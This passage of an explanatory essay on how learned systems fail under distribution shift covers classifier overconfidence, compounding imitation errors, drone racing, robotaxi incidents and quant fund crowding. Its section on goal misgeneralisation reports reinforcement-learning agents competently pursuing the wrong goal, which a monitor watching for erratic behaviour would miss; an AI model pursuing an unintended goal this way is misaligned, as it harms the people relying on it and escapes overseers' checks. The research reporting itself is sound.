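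The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. The input therefore stays in a single region beyond some value of α. There, the gap between the highest score and each of the others grows linearly with α, except in rare cases where two classes tie. The network's confidence in its top class is 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes), which approaches 1 as the gaps grow. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, confidence is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20.

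This behaviour comes from the network's structure, and Hein and colleagues showed that rescaling the outputs after training does not remove it. They also proved that an older type of network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular training examples, gives every class about the same probability far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) added a class to ReLU networks and proved that this class gets the highest probability far from the data.

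The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values in a photograph have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues tested images separately. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle in small photographs. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of those ten kinds, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on random noise, although none of its ten answers was right for the house numbers or the noise. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

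Training the network to give low confidence on noise reduced its confidence on house numbers to 26%. Its confidence stayed at 76% on another set of small photographs that were much more like the training set. So the unfamiliar inputs most likely to get a confident wrong answer were those that resembled its training data.

Distance from the training data cannot explain the overconfidence in the scanner example, because every combination of shadow and mark was common at the training hospital. A detector that checked one patient at a time would therefore find nothing unfamiliar at the second hospital.

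### Errors that lead to more errors

A system's own actions can also lead it to unfamiliar inputs. For example, engineers might train a model to copy an expert driver's steering from recordings, a method called imitation learning. The expert stays near the centre of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car close to the kerb. A small steering error moves the car slightly towards the kerb, where the model has had less training and is more likely to make another error.

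Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that errors can compound when a model is trained to imitate an expert. If the model errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert visited, it can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps once it is in control. For a driving model with ε = 0.1% and T = 100, the average would be 0.1 errors if each error had no effect on later steps. If the first error puts the car in a position where every later action is also wrong, the average is 4.9. Doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples that average, to about 19.

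Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, in which the model drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the model reached, and the model is retrained with those answers added to its training data. The extra cost is then about uTε, where T is the length of the drive, ε is now the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches, and u is the cost of one wrong action if the expert took over straight afterwards. If the expert could get back on course in a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert could not recover, for example because the car has gone over a cliff, u is large and there may be no improvement.

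Later theoretical work found a bigger problem for machines whose actions vary continuously, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems in which disturbances die out on their own and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. Even under these conditions, it constructs problems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic controller trained on recordings alone, relative to its error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the number of steps it runs. In a simulation of one such problem, applying no control at all did better in the long run than every learned controller tested.

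These are worst cases, and they can sometimes be avoided. Controllers that commit to several actions at a time, or that choose among actions more randomly, did better in the simulation. Recordings that cover a wide enough spread of situations also limit the growth. But if the machine is unstable, so that small disturbances grow unless corrected, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from recordings.

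The problem is milder for systems that choose from a fixed list, such as the next word or a chess move. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work showing that a suitable training penalty can remove any harmful dependence on length for these systems. In theory, a robot arm or an aircraft therefore has less protection from this failure than a text model.

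### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

In all these cases, the system fails at something it was supposed to do well. A system can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies this in systems trained by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program called an agent tries actions and receives rewards for good outcomes.

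Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, in which it starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, then moved it to random places for the test. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally skipped the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

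They found the same pattern in other games:

- In one maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the test offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape.
- In another, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it usually collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although extra keys earned nothing.

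During CoinRun training, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so the training process was underspecified. But unlike the image classifiers, which varied from seed to seed, these agents behaved consistently across seeds. The training method must have favoured one solution, probably because running right is simpler to learn than finding a coin.

Calling this a "goal" is an interpretation of the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin, but their results fit "move right" better. The agent reached the coin somewhat more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence.

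More varied training largely fixed the problem in this game. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent behaved correctly when it continued to learn on the altered levels without any reward there. All these fixes are easier when researchers already know which two goals they need to separate.

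Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lack of skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. The danger depends on how much the system can do, and a game character can do very little. A wrong goal is also harder to notice, since a monitor that checks for erratic movement would not flag a vehicle that drives smoothly and competently to the wrong place.

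### The racing drone

The racing drone Swift is a well-known example of a system that beat people under one set of conditions and then failed under another. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how Swift was built and raced against three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates. Each champion had a week to practise. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and recorded the fastest time.

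The researchers trained Swift's controller in a simulator and then corrected the simulator with data from flights on the same track. Human pilots can cope with changes in a track's appearance and with crashes, but the researchers warned that Swift could fail if the track looked different, for example under other lighting, and they had not trained it to recover from a crash.

The National Academies give no results for the races that human champions won on a slightly altered track, and the contest that Kaufmann and colleagues describe used a single track. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. It comes from the Zurich laboratory of Davide Scaramuzza, who also worked on Swift.

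Green and colleagues tested drone controllers that had each trained on one track, and none completed an unseen track. The controllers had in effect memorised one flight path. When the researchers added a gate on a drone's usual path, the drone crashed, even though keeping to that path would have taken it through the gate.

The researchers then trained one controller on many computer-generated tracks, replacing each track when the controller stopped improving on it. This controller completed 69.8% of unseen tracks when it received exact positions and speeds, and a version that worked mainly from camera images completed 60.8%. The best earlier method completed 2.4%. The controller was about 15% slower than controllers trained on a single track, and in real flights it completed all four tracks they set up. But it still failed on about 30% of unseen tracks in the wider test, and a single crash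 at racing speed often destroys the drone.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) describes a controller trained with randomly placed obstacles on a fixed track layout. It coped with new obstacle positions and small movements of the gates but failed on new layouts. Each of these controllers handled the kinds of change that its training had included, much like the agents in CoinRun.

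Green and colleagues say that human pilots, including beginners, can usually finish an unfamiliar track at the first attempt. If so, people are still much more reliable. Comparing them with a controller trained on a single track exaggerates the difference, though, because a champion has flown on many tracks, so the controller with varied training is the fairer comparison.

### What theory can guarantee

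In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a limit on how large a model's error can be in a new place. For a rule h chosen from a set H of possible rules, it is

error_new(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½d + λ

The first term is the rule's error rate on the training distribution. The second, ½d, is the difference between the two distributions as measured by rules in H. Each pair of rules in H disagrees at some rate on each distribution, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the two distributions that any single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H works well on both.

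The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves λ. In the new place, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½d more often than in training, and in training they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these gives the three terms.

In the scanner example, let H contain just two rules, "follow the mark" and "follow the shadow". They disagree on 27.5% of patients at the training hospital and 72.5% at the second, so ½d is 0.45. Following the shadow has an error rate of 0.25 at each hospital, so λ is 0.50.

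| | Follow the mark | Follow the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| ½d | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| λ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Upper limit on error at the second hospital | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Actual error at the second hospital | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The limit correctly allows for a disaster, but it doesn't help developers choose a rule. Only the training error differs between the two columns, so a developer who picked the rule with the lower limit would pick the shortcut. The limit is also hard to estimate in practice. Developers can estimate ½d from the second hospital's scans alone, but λ depends on the correct diagnoses there, which they usually lack before the system goes into use.

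Every method needs some assumption in place of that missing information. Two worlds could have identical training data but opposite right answers for some input that never occurs in it. Any training method produces the same model in both worlds, so the model's answer is wrong in one of them, and guessing at random is right only half the time. Simchowitz and colleagues use a similar argument in their proof, where the learner cannot tell from the expert's recordings which of two possible machines it is controlling, and the control that steadies one makes the other unstable.

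Some assumptions are also too weak to be useful. For example, we could assume that the new distribution contains the same cases as the training data, with frequencies that have changed by no more than a fixed amount. Arjovsky describes a result showing that for classification this assumption gives no reason to depart from ordinary training, because the model with the lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error. The worst case gives more weight to the cases a model gets wrong, and a model with fewer errors has fewer such cases.

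In the scanner example, this assumption would allow for a hospital where the shadow fails as well as one where the mark fails. The shadow is the better choice only if its 75% reliability is the same everywhere while the mark's reliability can change. A difference in the mark's reliability between two hospitals would be a clue that this is the case, and invariant training and causal models both use such clues. Data from a single hospital cannot provide this clue, however many patients it treats.

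## Driving: new combinations of events on public roads

Robotaxis are the best public test of how a learned system performs in an open world. They have driven hundreds of millions of miles without a human driver, and US regulators require their operators to report crashes. Cars run by Waymo, the largest operator, crash far less often than human drivers in the areas where they operate. But they have also driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and between the cones of closed freeway lanes.

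### The crash record

The most independent figure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Some press accounts, such as Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, put the figure at about 65% and date it to last year.

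The 68% figure covers only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Robotaxi operators had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so comparing all reported crashes would be unfair to the robotaxis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the written account of each incident and judged whether it met this standard. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, about 22% did. Waymo accounted for 89 of these, and in 64 of them nobody was supervising the car. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance.

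Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, its rate was 4% higher than the human one, though it had driven few miles there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that Waymo carried no passengers on freeways in those years, and that freeways account for 22% of police-recorded crashes involving human drivers. It also noted that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt, which makes their injury rate look better.

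Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than a comparison group, over more than 220 million miles in five areas to the end of March 2026. With data to June, Waymo reports a 95% reduction over 271.3 million miles. The comparison group is everyone driving a passenger vehicle in the same counties on roads other than freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

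Those percentages imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, even though the count is small. Three or fewer crashes would be very unlikely if the true average were above about nine, which is still about 85% below the human figure.

The comparison has other, more important limits. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober person in a new car. None of the cities gets much snow, and Waymo could not adjust for time of day. The tables combine deaths and serious injuries, so they give no separate death rate, which takes hundreds of millions of miles to establish. The results also cover only one company. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other operator because the others do not publish their driverless mileage. Engadget reports that Tesla's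 robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

The crashes that remain are mostly ordinary. By Waymo's count, its cars have had about 180 injury crashes. Of these, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, a type that has fallen by only 48%, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. So many of the remaining injuries probably come from human drivers hitting Waymo's cars from behind.

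This is evidence against the view that unfamiliar scenes cause most of the harm, at least the harm recorded in crash statistics. It is not conclusive, because the type of collision does not show why the robotaxi was slowing down. Engadget cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated vehicles often stop dangerously for harmless roadside objects.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

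Most of the unusual scenes that robotaxis have handled badly are made up of things they encounter every day. Suppose 20 conditions, such as rain, roadworks, a police car or a broken traffic light, each occur independently in 5% of scenes. Any particular four occur together in only 1 scene in 160,000. But there are 4,845 possible sets of four, and about 1 scene in 63 contains at least four conditions. A fleet can therefore collect thousands of examples of every condition and still keep encountering combinations it has hardly ever recorded.

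Real conditions are not independent, so some combinations are much more common than chance would produce and others are almost never seen. For example, a power cut on Saturday 20 December 2025 disabled the traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many did this at once that the requests piled up, and cars waited on streets that were already jammed. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

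Each car was in a situation its designers had planned for, but the number of cars in that situation at once was unfamiliar. If remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and a power cut raises the number they receive from 5 a minute to 15, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to be answered. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this. Waymo had adopted the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. It paused the service, told the cars to pull over, and afterwards began sending them information about regional outages so that they would need to request confirmation less often.

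### School buses, floods and closed lanes

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the arm had folded back, the first known case of a fault that led Waymo to issue a recall. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the stationary robotaxi was blocking the school bus,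 so the car moved off.

School buses are a familiar input in Texas, but the fault came from two parts of the software that had not interacted in this way before, and it appeared within weeks of an update. This fits Koopman's warning that every update may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo declined a request to stay out of Austin's school districts.

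Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. According to the district's letter, a student was still in the road in one case. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

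One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote employee's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used video to reconstruct it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, the first vehicle to do so. It then sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

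In the flood case, the system also detected the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, and it slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are permitted to drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads that were likely to flood. The new limits took effect the same day, yet in May Waymo had to pause its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. An operator can exclude flooded roads from the permitted conditions only if it can predict which roads will flood.

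Freeway construction zones have caused the most trouble. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A software update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway rides on 25 June.

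On 5 November three cars entered another closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic in a manoeuvre called a traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

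Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so its 95% figure doesn't cover them. The cars also failed in groups, as copies of the same software tend to do, with five failing on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three in November. A car that enters a closed lane at speed can kill several workers at once, and the absence of injuries so far may be partly luck.

Even so, these failures would have to become much more harmful to reverse the average safety advantage over human drivers. If they had caused ten more serious crashes over the same 271 million miles, the total would have been about 13 instead of 3, still 78% below the human figure. Crash statistics leave out some other harms, such as an ambulance losing four minutes behind a stationary robotaxi.

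### Are emergency scenes "edge cases"?

On 8 July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote an open letter to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services that the agency had found (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system is inadequate for its task even if nothing in it has broken. He added, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

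Whether Morrison is right depends on how one measures rarity, but on frequency the claim is clearly right. Waymo equates its 220 million miles with more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, or under 900,000 miles per lifetime. Its fleet now covers more than 4 million miles a week, so an event that an average driver meets once in a lifetime happens to some Waymo car four or five times a week. Emergency scenes are much more common than that. San Francisco's fire chief documented 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency responses in the first part of 2023, according to FreightWaves.

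Even a common kind of scene, such as a fire, can contain unfamiliar inputs, because no two fires look alike. On 20 June 2026, for example, an empty car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, met heavy smoke that hid a fire scene the crews had not yet marked off with cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that the car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it out in reverse, and the crews then placed cones. Zoox found no similar event in its records and recalled all 105 of its vehicles that had the software.

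The scene had smoke but not the usual cones and lights. If Zoox's cars had learned or been programmed to recognise emergency scenes mainly by those cues, smoke alone would not have been enough, much as a classifier that relies on grass misses a cow on a beach. This is a guess, because Zoox did not publish the cause in that detail.

On the evening of 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. When they tried to go home, robotaxis blocked intersections and left some drivers stuck for over three hours. At least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks and one caught fire, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, which drew on reporting by the *New York Times*. The training data may have hardly covered lit fireworks in the road, but that is probably not true of the crowd, since the city holds the show on a well-known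 date.

Failing to detect a hazard and failing to respond to it properly need different remedies. When a car detects floodwater and drives on, engineers have to change how it responds, because more pictures of floods will not help. When it does not detect smoke, they need to improve its perception or its ability to notice that its view has become unreliable. By the companies' own accounts, the flood and the first school bus failures were mostly failures of response, and the smoke case was a failure of detection. Waymo gives both explanations for the construction zones. The term "edge case" covers all of these, and using it as an explanation tends to suggest that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

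NHTSA has begun work on the first national performance standards for automated vehicles. An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that the standards should require companies to list the situations in which ordinary driving rules conflict with emergency directions or temporary conditions, and to demonstrate what their cars do in each. This would cover foreseeable cases, such as police directing traffic, but anything missing from the list would remain untested.

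### Earlier crashes

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did so, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a marked crossing. The safety driver was not watching the road.

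Pedestrians and bicycles are among the most familiar things on a road. But a person pushing a bicycle across a dark multi-lane road did not fit clearly into either category, and the tracking software made the problem much worse.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it followed its rule to pull over after a collision, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Carnegie Mellon researchers cited by FreightWaves found that the software had lost track of her after the impact. Cruise's permits were suspended, and the company later admitted filing a false report about the crash.

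Pulling over is sensible after almost any collision, but this combination of events made it dangerous. In May 2025, Zoox issued a recall for a related weakness. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox car that was stopped or barely moving could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying beside it and then drive off. Zoox noted that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff.

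Tesla's Autopilot, which needs a driver to supervise it, failed twice in the same way. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida drove under the white side of a lorry crossing its path, and the Tesla's driver died. In 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry in the same state. This kind of crash was already known by then, and the NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to identify crossing lorries.

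### How companies work on the tail

The main method is the slow loop that Dietterich described, in which engineers collect failures from the fleet, correct the software and send out a new version. Going by the recall filings, Waymo needed 56 days from the first known school bus event to the last updated car, and 79 days from the first construction-zone event on its list. Zoox needed 25 days for the smoke problem. But with both buses and construction zones, the same kind of failure came back after Waymo had declared it fixed. The loop is evidently better at removing a particular cause of failure than at making cars competent in a whole class of scene.

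Companies also create rare events in simulators. Suppose a dangerous cut-in by another vehicle happens once in 100,000 miles, and the car crashes in 1 of every 1,000 of them. Ordinary simulated driving would need about a billion miles to produce ten crashes. A simulator that starts every run with a cut-in needs only 10,000 runs. The tester then multiplies the crash rate per run by how often cut-ins really happen:

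crashes per mile = (10 / 10,000) × (1 / 100,000) = 1 in 100 million

This is the same weighting by P_use(x)/P_train(x) that corrects for covariate shift, with the simulator's distribution in place of P_train(x). It greatly reduces the amount of driving needed, but the real frequency of events still has to be estimated from road data, and the simulated drivers have to behave like real ones.

Someone also has to think of the event, and generative simulators are meant to help with this. In February 2026 Waymo announced its World Model, which adapts a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive video. It produces matching camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses) for scenes that the cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado. Simulation is hardest to validate for the events that most need it. Engineers can check a simulated cut-in against thousands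 of real ones, but they have almost nothing to check a simulated tornado against, so a good result there is weaker evidence.

Another approach uses knowledge from outside driving. Models trained on large amounts of text and images have learned something about fires, floods and parades. Waymo has described adding such a model, based on Google's Gemini, alongside its faster driving software. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road with enough room to drive past. A planner that considers only free space would go through the gap, while a model with some general knowledge about fire could recommend turning round. The approach suits the problem well because it works even if the fleet has never encountered a burning car. It is hard to tell how much it helps on the road, because Waymo's safety figures are for the whole system, and neither Waymo nor Zoox attributes any of its recall fixes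 to a model of this kind.

As a last resort, the car relies on a remote employee, who usually gives information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. This lets a company operate in places where its software is not yet reliable alone, and Waymo's construction-zone remedy included a greater role for remote staff. But the arrangement can fail when many cars need help at once, as the power cut showed. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard when they handle each car separately.

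Remote staff also make mistakes, as the Austin bus incident shows, and those mistakes limit how far better software can reduce errors. If cars ask about 1 bus in 10 and staff get 1 answer in 100 wrong, cars will wrongly pass 1 bus in 1,000 even if the software itself makes no errors. Neither Waymo's account of the power cut nor the NTSB's report gives the rate of late or wrong answers. For a driverless service that relies on people for its hardest cases, that rate is as much a part of the safety record as the number of crashes.

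## Trading: relationships that change once they are relied on

Traders act on predictions of share prices, and their trades move those prices. A model's predictions can therefore become wrong because people trade on them, whereas a car's software does not change the depth of floodwater by learning to recognise it. Markets thus produce concept shift, in which the right answer for the same input changes, as well as unfamiliar inputs.

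Suppose a model has learned that shares which fall sharply for no apparent reason rise by 1% the next day. Suppose also that every $10 million of buying raises the price of such a share by 0.1%. The model's input, a sharp fall, is the same however much firms buy afterwards, so it still forecasts a 1% rise. If firms using the model together buy $50 million on the evening of the fall, half of the rise has already happened, and the forecast for the next day is twice the true figure. If they buy $100 million, no rise is left. If they then need cash and sell what they bought, they push the price down by 1% when the model predicted a rise.

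A real pattern of this kind faded over twelve years. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple rule that each day buys the previous day's worst-performing US shares and bets against the best-performing ones. The rule earned an average of 1.38% a day before trading costs in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Over the same period, the hedge funds most likely to use such strategies grew to more than $160 billion in assets. Competition contributed to the decline, as did lower volatility in share prices and changes in how exchanges quote prices.

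Developers cannot easily make up for such changes with more data, because they cannot collect more financial crises the way a carmaker can film more rain. Even with daily prices for thousands of shares, each crisis counts as roughly one example, because many of the shares move together then.

### Losses that the model rules out

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the typical size of a change, and statements like Viniar's usually assume that daily changes follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues calculated how rare such losses would then be in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2008). A loss of 5 standard deviations should occur about once in 14,000 years, and a loss of 8 should take far longer than the universe has existed.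 A loss of 25 should take about 10¹³⁵ years, so it is much more likely that the model was wrong. Kay, an economist, takes Viniar to have meant that prices moved far more than anything his risk managers had experienced.

Khandani and Lo's trading rule, which lost 6.85% over three days in August 2007, shows how a model fitted to calm years produces such numbers. If daily returns are independent and normal, with an average near zero, the standard deviation over three days is √3 times the daily one. The table compares this loss with the rule's volatility in three different years.

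| Year used to fit the model | Daily standard deviation | Size of the loss | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.52% | 7.6 standard deviations | Once in about 800 billion years |
| 1998 | 0.84% | 4.7 | Once in about 10,000 years |
| 2000 | 1.68% | 2.4 | Once in about 16 months |

A risk manager who relied on the most recent full year would have considered the loss impossible, while one who remembered 2000 would have expected something like it fairly often. Low profits also encouraged larger bets. A fund that held $2 of positions for each dollar of its own capital in 1998 would have needed almost $9 in 2007 to earn as much from the rule.

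One remedy is to use a distribution with fatter tails, which assigns a higher probability to extreme days. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a 10-standard-deviation day a probability of about 1 in 10²³ under the normal distribution but 1 in 203 under a fat-tailed one of the same scale. Someone who was 99.9% sure that the normal distribution was correct should, after one such day, lower that probability to about 1 in 10¹⁸.

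Under this fat-tailed distribution, a 25-standard-deviation day comes about once in five years. Dowd and colleagues dismissed fat tails as irrelevant, arguing that such a day would stay practically impossible even if its probability rose by a hundred orders of magnitude. That is true of some other fat-tailed distributions. Even under this one, three such days in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 2 billion if the days were independent. To explain "several days in a row", a model also needs losses on one day to make losses on the next more likely.

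### Quantitative funds, August 2007

The funds in trouble that August chose shares by statistical methods. They bought some shares and sold others short (sold borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less) so that general rises and falls in the market would cancel out. On 7 and 8 August the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose, but these funds lost heavily. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the most consistently profitable funds.

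Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales pushed down shares that similar funds owned, and when it bought back shares to close its short positions, it pushed up shares that those funds had also sold short. The other funds then cut their own positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further in the same directions.

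The simulated rule lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86% on 7, 8 and 9 August and regained 5.92% on the 10th. With $8 of positions per dollar of capital, it would have lost just over a quarter of its money in three days and then gained 24% in one. A fund that kept its positions all week would have ended about 5.5% down, but one that closed them on the 9th would have missed the recovery. The rule also tended to increase its bets as they lost money, because it rated a share that kept falling as a better purchase each day.

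Backtesting, or running a strategy on past prices, would not have revealed the danger. The same rule made money as usual for most of August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 more money was invested in similar strategies, with more borrowing, and that more funds held both shares and credit investments.

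Their evidence is indirect, and they call their explanation tentative, because they had no access to the funds' records. Their follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), supports the explanation with data on individual transactions. A simulated market-making strategy, which continually offers to buy and sell, lost money that week but was profitable before and after.

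Because the simulated rule was fixed rather than learned, the case shows that crowding can reverse a reliable pattern, but not that learned models are worse than other methods. Khandani and Lo illustrate crowding with an imaginary strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells those with even ones. If enough funds adopted it, one fund's hurried exit would hurt all the others, even though the strategy has no logic. Learning can still contribute to crowding, because models fitted to the same price history tend to find the same patterns.

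### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

The best account of this crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. At 2:32 p.m., with prices already unsettled by the European debt crisis, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

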